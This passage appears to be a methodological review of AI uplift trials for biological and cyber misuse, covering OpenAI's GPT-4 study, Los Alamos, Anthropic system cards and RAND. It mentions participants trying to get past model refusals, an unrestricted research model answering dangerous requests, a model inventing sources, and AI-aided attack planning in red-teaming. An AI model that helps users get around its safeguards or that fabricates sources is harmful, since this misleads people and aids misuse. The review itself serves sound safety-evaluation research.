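Differences in AI literacy can also distort the comparison within a small trial. If three of ten participants are skilled users, random assignment to two arms of five has a one-in-six chance of putting all three in the same arm. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing people's skill first and randomising skilled and unskilled users separately. They can also adjust for skill in the analysis or, as Hong and colleagues did, train everyone beforehand. Training makes the participants more alike, but the result then applies to people with that training, which a threat actor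 may not have.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues tested whether AI could improve practical skill, since earlier biological studies had mostly assessed written plans. They randomly assigned their ten volunteers to two arms of five. The control arm had the internet, and the AI arm also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

Participants had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Everyone received the same instructions and standard equipment, and a technician had already checked that the task worked with the supplied materials. The researchers then used a chemical test to look for proinsulin.

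While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video as well as text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used its written instructions. Its instructions also often included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based o1 seemed to solve these problems, although participants said its long answers slowed them down.

When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help writing another prompt. People who failed could make a second attempt after brief guidance. On the first attempt, four people in the control arm and all five in the AI arm passed the first day. The second day was harder, and only one person in the control arm and three in the AI arm passed it. All four then completed the third day.

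Romero-Severson and colleagues report the second attempt inconsistently. They write that one more control participant succeeded, which would make two of five, but they give the total as three of five. Their record of individual results supports three. However, they had defined success as detecting the protein, and the final test did not detect it in the sample from one of those three people or in one of the four samples from the AI arm.

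| Way of counting | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 |
| Finished within two attempts, from the written account of extra successes | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 40 |
| Finished within two attempts, from individual results | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Protein detected | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 |

With so few people, none of these differences is strong evidence. Even if AI had no effect, a gap in the AI arm's favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about 26% of the time. For the count based on the final test, the figure is 50%. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the pilot was too small to reach statistical significance and say only that its results are consistent with uplift.

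### How a capable control arm hides uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task had low "resolution", meaning that too many people could do it without AI. If three of five control participants finish, AI can raise the success rate by at most 40 percentage points, from 60% to 100%.

The same amount of help also becomes harder to detect as the control arm's success rate rises. Suppose that half of the people who would fail without AI succeed with it. If 10% of the control arm succeeds, the AI arm reaches 55%, and researchers would need fewer than 20 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 60% of the control arm succeeds, the AI arm reaches 80%, and they would need about 80 people in each arm. If 90% succeeds, the AI arm reaches only 95%, and they would need about 430 in each.

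A high control rate can reflect the participants as well as the task. Employees of a scientific laboratory may be used to following technical instructions even if they have never worked with bacteria. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording each participant's demographics, but they don't give the education or occupations of their own ten, so readers can't judge how much such experience mattered. The expert help probably raised the control rate too, and the researchers caution that this help makes their estimate of the task's difficulty unreliable.

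A much harder task can create the opposite problem. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the control arm in their trial to complete the main sequence of tasks, but fewer than 7% did. The AI arm did no better, which left too few successes for a useful comparison.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easier task more demanding by limiting time, leaving out some supplies or mislabelling samples. They intend these obstacles to be hard to diagnose without AI. This would make uplift easier to detect, but could also exaggerate it unless the threat actor would face similar obstacles.

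They also suggest dividing the task into independent parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next, and recording the mistakes made in each. Participants in the pilot couldn't go on to the next day's work after a failure, so when the control participant failed on the first day, that attempt gave no information about the second day's work, where most of the other failures occurred.

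## How should a gap between expert and student results be read?

Some uplift studies recruit both experts and students and report an uplift for each group. A larger uplift among experts can have explanations other than AI helping trained people more. OpenAI's January 2024 study found such a gap, and OpenAI published enough detail to show that it had many possible explanations. The versions of GPT-4 in the study are long out of date, so its results don't show what current systems can do.

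### What OpenAI did and found

In OpenAI's study, half of the 50 experts and half of the 50 students had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet, so each of the four groups had 25 people. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different process and organism so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three.

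Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out.

| Measure | Experts' average gain with GPT-4 | Students' average gain with GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
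| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

OpenAI also measured how innovative the answers were, how long participants took and how difficult they found the tasks. GPT-4 made no clear difference to any of these.

### What differed besides expertise

Random assignment makes the comparison within each cohort fair, but researchers can't randomly assign who has a PhD. Any other difference between the cohorts could also explain why the experts gained 0.63 points more. This problem is called confounding.

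The most serious difference was that students used the standard GPT-4, which refused some dangerous requests, while experts used a research version that answered such requests directly. OpenAI limited that version to the vetted experts for security reasons. A keyword search found refusals in 30 student conversations (about 10%) and 3 expert ones (about 1%). When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals, the numbers were much closer, at 28 for students and 17 for experts. Both counts include a few technical errors. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get past the refusals, which probably reduced their uplift.

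The research version differed from the standard model in other ways too. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. It was also more likely to name sources, some of which it had invented. Longer answers could have raised the experts' completeness scores even if the experts added nothing of their own.

In OpenAI's study, every expert with AI used the research version of the model and every student with AI used the standard version, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the model from the effect of expertise. To separate them, OpenAI would have needed to give some experts the standard version or some students the research version.

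The students, however, had more experience with AI. About half of them used language models every day, while very few experts did. OpenAI trained all the participants and hoped that a model without refusals would make up for the experts' lack of practice. It found no effect of earlier AI use on accuracy, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

The experts also worked at a secure site, without their phones, while a supervisor watched their screens. Students had live supervision too, but not this extra security. If some students in the control arm secretly used a chatbot, the measured uplift for students would be too low. OpenAI reported no such cheating, and had warned participants that it would disqualify anyone who cheated.

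The students also had more advanced training than OpenAI had expected, so the two cohorts differed less than it had intended. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them.

| Difference | Experts | Students | Likely effect on the experts' lead in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Research version that answered directly | Standard version with refusals | Makes it larger |
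| Earlier AI use | Very few used it daily | About half used it daily | Makes it smaller |
| Supervision | On site, without phones, screens watched | Live, with less security | Unclear, but larger if control students cheated |
| Training | PhD and laboratory experience | More than OpenAI had planned | Makes it smaller, if training increases uplift |

Nobody knows how large these effects were or whether they cancelled out. Expertise might have made no difference, and the better model might have produced the whole gap. Expertise might also have made a difference of more than 0.63 points, which the students' greater practice with AI partly hid.

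The uplift within each cohort doesn't have this problem. But the experts' uplift of 0.88 points came from a model that OpenAI did not offer to the public, so it may not apply to an expert using the ordinary product.

### The dispute over multiple tests

OpenAI reported that none of its results were statistically significant. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, for a total of 50 combinations. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, we would expect two or three of these to appear significant by chance.

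OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.1% instead of 5%. In groups of 25 people, that roughly doubles the average gain needed for significance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, without specifying the cohort, that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

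Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction had hidden a worrying result. He said the correction is for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one comes out significant. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. He also objected that 25 people per arm were too few to show that GPT-4 had no important effect.

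The correction has some merit, however, because OpenAI tested dozens of outcomes, and total accuracy is the measure on which the experts gained most. A single uncorrected test is sound if researchers choose it before they see the results, but a critic who chooses it afterwards may be picking the most favourable one. Marcus himself wanted a follow-up with more experts and one test registered in advance.

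Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker because it treats the results on five tasks as independent, though the same people did all five. On each task, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But if the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few unusually good biologists, they would have raised its results on every task. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against treating repeated observations of the same people as independent evidence.

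OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to Marcus. It had already conceded part of his case in the study by noting that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real risk could be much worse. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants. He thought OpenAI may have overstated the results by describing the uplift as mild at most, since the study tested access to information and not the ability to create a threat.

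On balance, the results suggest, but don't establish, that the research version helped experts somewhat with written tasks. The dispute does not settle whether experts gained more than students. Marcus contrasted the two groups, writing that students were less of a worry because few reached a high score, while experts "really do seem to be helped". To support that contrast, he would have needed to test the difference between the two groups' uplifts.

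### How uncertain is the difference between the uplifts?

The uncertainty depends on how much individual scores vary, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. Assume that it was 2 points in each arm. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, can then be worked out in three steps:

1. For the average score in one arm, it is 2 / √25 = 0.40.
2. For one cohort's uplift, which is the difference between two averages, it is √(0.40² + 0.40²) = 0.57.
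3. For the difference between two uplifts, it is √(0.57² + 0.57²) = 0.80.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the 0.63-point difference in accuracy gains, that is 1.57 points each way, so the interval runs from about −0.94 to 2.20. The results are therefore compatible with experts gaining over two points more than students, and with students gaining nearly a point more than experts.

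The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption and may be slightly high. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, their standard deviation was probably below about 1.9, because with a larger one a gain of 0.88 would not have been significant even without the correction. A smaller standard deviation would make the interval narrower.

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of each uplift | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
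|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | −0.94 to 2.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.55 to 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.15 to 1.41 |

The interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8. Even then, it would account only for chance, not for the two models or the other differences between the cohorts.

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why it is hard to detect an interaction, which is a difference between two effects, such as the uplifts of two cohorts. In a balanced study, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the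 interaction as reliably as the average effect.

A study needs fewer extra participants when the effect differs a lot between cohorts. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the effect is 70% smaller in the second group than in the first. Each arm then needs four times as many people as in a simple two-arm study, and there are twice as many arms, so a study of 100 people becomes one of 800. In OpenAI's results, the students' gain in accuracy was 72% smaller than the experts', which is close to this example.

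If the true difference were 0.63 points and the standard deviation were 2, OpenAI's study would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. An 80% chance would require about 320 people in each arm, or nearly 1,300 altogether. Besides its cost, a study that large would teach more people about biological threats, and OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as it could to such information.

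### When only one cohort's uplift is significant

Small studies of two cohorts often produce a significant uplift in one but not the other. *Assessing differences of significance* (Vanhove, 2014) describes a design just like OpenAI's, in which researchers split each of two groups into control and experimental conditions. Researchers who find a significant effect in only one group routinely conclude that the groups respond differently, but two separate tests can't show that.

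*The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's accuracy results would follow the same pattern if the standard deviation were 1.5. If GPT-4 had no effect, experts would gain at least 0.88 by chance about 2% of the time, and students would gain at least 0.25 about 28% of the time. Without the correction, only the experts' result would be significant. But if the true uplifts were equal, the measured uplifts would still differ by at least 0.63 in either direction about 30% of the time.

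Often only one cohort shows a statistically significant uplift, even when AI helps both equally. If each cohort is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the uplift, the chance that exactly one result is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If each cohort has only a 50% chance, the figure rises to 50%, so half of such studies would seem to show a difference between cohorts that doesn't exist.

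The mistake is widespread in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether males and females respond differently to a treatment. Researchers directly compared the two effects in only 29% of cases. In the rest, they most often relied on whether each sex's result was significant.

A direct comparison can also mislead if readers take a non-significant result as evidence that the cohorts respond alike. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials seldom have enough participants to detect differences between subgroups, so these tests can give "a false sense of consistency". OpenAI's study would not have justified claiming either that experts and students gained equally or that experts gained more.

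*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* recommends reporting the estimated difference with its interval for comparisons like this one. This is more informative than reporting "not significant", which could describe either a precise result near zero or a very uncertain one. An interval from −0.94 to 2.20 clearly shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Four comparisons in the same study

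"The gap between experts and novices" can mean several things. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 5% to 15%, and experts' from 60% to 80%. These figures allow at least four useful comparisons.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided gap | 60 − 5 | Experts lead by 55 points | Does the task require expertise? |
| Novice uplift | 15 − 5 | 10 points | How much does AI help novices? |
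| Expert uplift | 80 − 60 | 20 points | How much does AI help experts? |
| Aided novices against unaided experts | 15 − 60 | Novices trail by 45 points | Can AI make up for a lack of training? |

Only the two uplifts compare randomly assigned groups. The unaided gap and the comparison of aided novices with unaided experts are both between novices and experts, so age, motivation, time limits and other differences between the groups can affect the results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, the experts who set the reference scores had much less time per question than the novices on several of the tests.

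Novices with AI can match unaided experts even when the uplift is small. If novices succeed 55% of the time without AI and experts 60%, an uplift of 5 points closes the gap. If novices start at 5%, an uplift of 40 points still leaves them 15 points behind. A report that novices "reached expert level" needs to include the novices' unaided score. Without it, readers can't tell whether the AI helped a lot or the experts had little advantage to begin with.

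In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 brought the students' average accuracy on two of the five tasks up to that of the experts who had only the internet. The students' average gain across all five tasks was 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points in total, so they probably started not far below the experts on those two tasks.

When neither group uses AI, a small gap between experts and students has several possible explanations. In OpenAI's study, the students had more training than planned, and a PhD in biology doesn't guarantee knowledge of the specific methods in a task. The tasks may also have depended more on searching for information than on laboratory experience. OpenAI reported that step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than it had expected. If the internet alone could bring students close to experts, the study would be a poor test of whether AI can replace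 advanced training.

Similar averages also do not show that the two groups performed equally well. With 25 people per arm and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for a difference between two averages extends about 1.1 points either way. Scores on a single task usually vary more than averages over five tasks, so those two results were probably more uncertain.

### Points, ratios and odds

Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the invented example, experts gain 20 percentage points and novices gain only 10, but the novices' success rate triples while the experts' rises by a third.

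Another way to compare the results is by odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 (0.8 / 0.2). AI multiplies the novices' odds by 3.35 and the experts' odds by 2.67.

| Scale | Novices, 5% to 15% | Experts, 60% to 80% | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 3 | 1.33 | Novices |
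| Ratio of odds | 3.35 | 2.67 | Novices |
| Fall in the failure rate | 11% | 50% | Experts |

The same figures can support opposite claims about skill levelling, in which AI narrows the skill gap by helping less skilled people more. With AI, the experts' lead over novices grows from 55 to 65 percentage points, but the ratio of their success rate to the novices' falls from 12 (60 / 5) to 5.3 (80 / 15).

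Percentage points are the most useful scale for estimating how many more people would succeed. AI would add about 100 successes if 1,000 novices attempted the task, and about 4 if 20 experts did.

Many statistical models use odds to analyse success and failure, so a researcher who finds no sign that training changes the effect of AI may only mean that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by about the same amount. If AI triples the odds, a success rate of 5% rises to 13.6%, 50% rises to 75%, and 95% rises to 98.3%. In percentage points, the uplifts are 8.6, 25 and 3.3, so people in the middle of the range would seem to benefit most even though everyone's odds triple.

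An example from Marcus shows how the choice of scale affects the impression a result gives. On one of OpenAI's tasks, 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 4 of the 25 with it. He described this as a fourfold increase, and it is also an increase of 12 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they are imprecise because only five experts scored that high. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of those five would still be in the group with GPT-4 about 17% of the time. If one more expert without GPT-4 had scored an 8, the increase would have been twofold.

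A point may also be worth more at some places on a 10-point scale than at others. OpenAI explains that in principle only a 10 for accuracy means someone has completed a step of the process. A rise from 9 to 10 might therefore make a plan work, while a rise from 2 to 3 would not. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that all 25 experts improved by about a point, or that 4 of them improved by 5.5 points and the rest not at all. The second pattern would be more worrying if those four ended up with nearly complete plans.

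For this reason, OpenAI also counted how many people reached a score it considered concerning. It mainly used a threshold of 8 out of 10, but also tried others. At both 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold more often than those without it. The difference was moderately large but not statistically significant.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A task can hide uplift if it is too easy for the participants (a ceiling effect) or too hard (a floor effect), as the Los Alamos pilot and the Boston-area trial illustrate. If either effect is stronger in one cohort than in the other, it can make the cohorts' uplifts look different when they are not, or hide a real difference.

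If AI gave everyone enough knowledge to earn two more points on a 10-point test, novices who started at 3 would rise to 5, but experts who started at 9 could only rise to 10. The maximum score would hide half of the experts' improvement, so a reader might wrongly conclude that AI helps novices twice as much.

A ceiling effect was unlikely to be a major problem in OpenAI's study, because very few people scored 9 or 10 except on the first task, ideation. A floor effect is more plausible because, as Walsh points out, participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps, even correct ones.

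This rule could have reduced the students' measured uplift more than the experts'. Suppose one part of a task has five steps. Without AI, a student misses the first step but gets the second and third right. With AI, the student still misses the first step but gets the other four right, so the score is zero both times. An expert gets the first three steps right without AI and all five with it, so the expert's score rises by two steps. AI helped each of them get two more steps right, but only the expert's score showed uplift.

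OpenAI had a sensible reason for the rule. A person who fails at a basic step can't complete the steps that depend on it, so the score may be a reasonable guide to whether someone could have carried out the plan as written. It is a worse guide to how much useful information the AI provided, and it may underestimate what a novice could do after discovering the missing step.

Innovation scores were low in every arm, so they show little about either cohort. OpenAI suggested that participants had no reason to invent anything because well-known techniques were enough for the tasks. If so, the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have helped an expert with something new.

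Researchers can reveal these problems by reporting how many people in each arm got the lowest and highest possible scores, as well as the averages. They can also include tasks of varying difficulty, so that some unaided novices succeed and some unaided experts fail. A comparison of uplift between the cohorts is easier to trust if it holds on tasks where neither cohort scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

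## Do novices or experts gain more from AI help?

There are good reasons to expect either novices or experts to gain more from AI help. AI can give novices knowledge that experts already have, which narrows the skill gap between them (skill levelling). But experts can ask better questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers, so the same AI may help them more and widen the gap.

Suppose that, without AI, novices succeed at a task 10% of the time and experts 50% of the time. If an AI answers correctly 60% of the time no matter who asks, and everyone copies its answer, both groups succeed 60% of the time. Novices gain 50 percentage points and experts gain 10.

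Now suppose the AI's answer depends on how well the user asks. It gives a correct answer to 20% of novices and 70% of experts. Experts also notice four out of five wrong answers and correct half of the ones they notice, which adds another 12 points (30 × 0.8 × 0.5). Experts then succeed 82% of the time, a gain of 32 points, while novices gain 10.

Whether novices or experts gain more depends on how much the user's skill affects the help they get from the AI, and on how much of the task the AI leaves to the user.

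### Evidence from ordinary work

Researchers who study ordinary jobs can recruit the people they want to know about. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers, while the most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

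This skill levelling probably happened because the assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and could pass on habits that newcomers would otherwise have taken months to acquire. The best agents already had those habits. Customer support suits this kind of help because the same problems keep coming up. For a rare and difficult task, an AI would have fewer good examples to learn from.

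METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, studied people with much more expertise. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for years. The researchers randomly chose which of 246 tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers had expected it to save time and still believed afterwards that it had.

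These developers knew their own code so well that AI had little to add, and they spent time checking and correcting what it wrote. So experts who can spot AI's errors won't necessarily gain from using it. The trial included no novices, so we can't tell from it whether they would have gained more.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that this result was already out of date. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving may have been larger. A misuse trial could have a similar problem if experts who rely on AI refuse to join because they might have to work without it.

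### Novices in the laboratory

The eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with practical biology. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was the share of participants who completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

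So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. In a separate survey, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

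Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which used each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

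This pooled estimate is more informative than the comparison of nine finishers, but Hong and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The benefit is most likely modest. The upper limit applies to novices using mid-2025 chatbots, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for newer systems.

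The benefit varied between tasks. The AI arm did best at growing cells, for which the models could give step-by-step instructions, and succeeded about six days sooner than the control arm. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. However, leaving out the others reduces the benefit of random assignment, because AI may have affected who kept coming.

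Participants had more trouble with a task that involved assembling pieces of DNA. The models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI arm submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but their requests were correct about as often, as one would expect if they couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

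Hong and colleagues think expertise may explain why models do so well on biology tests but helped the novices in their trial so little. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise an incomplete answer. Trained researchers have also reported good results from working with AI. The explanation is reasonable, but the trial could not test it because it had no expert cohort.

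The trial's subgroup tests found no sign that earlier experience of biology or AI changed the uplift, but they are weak evidence that experience makes no difference. They covered only the cell-growing task, because the other tasks had too few successes, and they could have detected only a very large difference. If the researchers had split participants into equal halves by experience, a rough calculation from the success rates suggests that AI's effect on the odds of success would have had to be nearly four times as large in one half as in the other to reach statistical significance.

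The cell-growing task may also be a poor test for an advantage of expertise, because the models' instructions were good enough for beginners to follow. If training helps people catch an AI's mistakes, the benefit should be larger on the DNA task, where the models made many.

### Novices at a screen

AI helped novices far more in the study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure seems to be an odds ratio.

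In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% with AI, while experts scored 31%. On a virology test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On the fourth test, which covered molecular biology methods, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

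The novices had much more time per question than the experts, which probably affected the results. Novices recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, and on the pathogen test, the scores of novices with AI rose as they worked. Comparing the experts' scores with the novices' guesses after 30 minutes would be fairer. The scores of novices without AI barely changed with more time, but experts might have used it better because they would have known where to look.

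No expert used AI, which is a bigger limitation for comparing who gains more. If experts with AI had scored 75% on the pathogen test, they would have gained 44 points, more than the novices' 31. If they had scored 45%, they would have gained only 14. The results show that AI can take novices past unaided experts on some written questions, which is worrying in itself, but experts could still have gained more.

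AI working alone outscored novices using AI, which gives a better clue to the mechanism. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, it scored 61% and they scored 42%. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. In the AI arm, 83% of participants tried to verify the AI's answers at least once, but someone who can't tell which answers are correct may replace a good answer with a bad one.

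In the invented example where everyone copied the AI's answer, users didn't affect its accuracy, but here they seem to have reduced it. An expert might do better than the AI does on its own by correcting its mistakes, but a novice could probably improve just by interfering less, which requires no training in biology.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, which may explain some of the novices' advantage.

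AI gave no clear uplift on a long virology exercise, where the AI arm scored 53% and the control arm 58%. Both arms had received the main scientific paper on the method, so they had to interpret a source rather than find one. If that explains the result, much of the uplift on other tests came from AI finding information that an expert might already know. The evidence is limited because only about 15 people did the exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

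AI can also answer written questions by itself, but in a laboratory a person still has to handle the samples and notice when something looks wrong. This probably explains some of the difference from Hong and colleagues' results, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how they measured success.

### Experts who used AI

Some of the missing evidence on experts comes from system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no experience in weapons or biodefence 16 hours to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

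The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten others who had used an older model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. AI therefore seems to have helped people with advanced training, and the better model seems to have helped them more, although Anthropic acknowledges that differences between the trials' conditions may explain part of the result.

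Anthropic then had the model attempt the task as an agent, planning the work and using software tools without a biologist. Five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures. That is too few attempts to show that the model alone did better than the biologists who used it, but the biologists' PhDs did not clearly improve the average score.

More than a dozen specialists also took part in red-teaming. Several concluded that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may get this impression because they have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. This is a serious problem for any study that asks people how much AI helped them, because the novices who are worst at spotting errors may report the largest benefit. Experienced developers can misjudge the benefit too, as those in METR's study were wrong about even their own speed.

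Some of Anthropic's other findings seem to favour experts, but they may reflect an advantage the experts already had. With the model's help, specialists could consistently construct largely feasible plans for a catastrophic attack, while the PhD biologists without weapons expertise could not. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies capabilities people already have. But both groups used AI, and the card notes that experts can already find credible ways to cause such harm, so the comparison may not measure uplift.

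The June 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, contains evidence on both sides. In chemistry, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model's help on scientific tasks. That fits the idea that people who ask better questions get more from AI. Non-experts still did significantly better with the model than a control group with only the internet, though some of these exercises counted people with PhDs as non-experts.

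A biology exercise suggested the opposite. Anthropic gave six biologists with PhDs the problem of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Each worked for 16 hours with Mythos 5 and a partner expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

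Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the sample is too small to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance 20% of the time. Nobody attempted the problem without AI, so we also don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. And the partners may have mattered as much as the model, since they supplied AI literacy that an ordinary generalist would lack.

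In a separate Mythos 5 trial, five teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift when planning a biological attack, but experts found critical gaps in all five plans. The red-teamers also complained that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. These results suggest that AI can make a non-expert's plan look much better before it makes the plan work.

System cards rarely give enough detail to settle such questions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests on a newer model, says that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also criticizes Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check its conclusions.

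### Cyberattacks by skill level

RAND's cybersecurity trial is one of the few that gave AI to people at different skill levels and compared each level with its own control group. From September 2025 to January 2026, participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Half had chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

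This looks like skill levelling, a possibility Aguirre and colleagues mention. But most of their uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and the difference between two uplifts is harder to measure than either one. If the 157 participants had been split evenly between two tiers, and about half of each group had completed the attack, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would extend about 31 points either way. Technical participants could therefore have gained considerably more than novices.

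The apparent levelling comes from a single task. Almost nobody in any tier completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks can't show whether novices or experts gain more.

Speed showed a similar pattern. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed. AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, which would make the AI group look slower than it was. If that happened more often among novices, the true difference in speedup between the tiers was larger.

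The models' refusals may have held back everyone in the AI arm. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. Novices might find refusals harder to deal with because they know fewer legitimate ways to ask for the same information, but the published summary doesn't break refusals down by skill.

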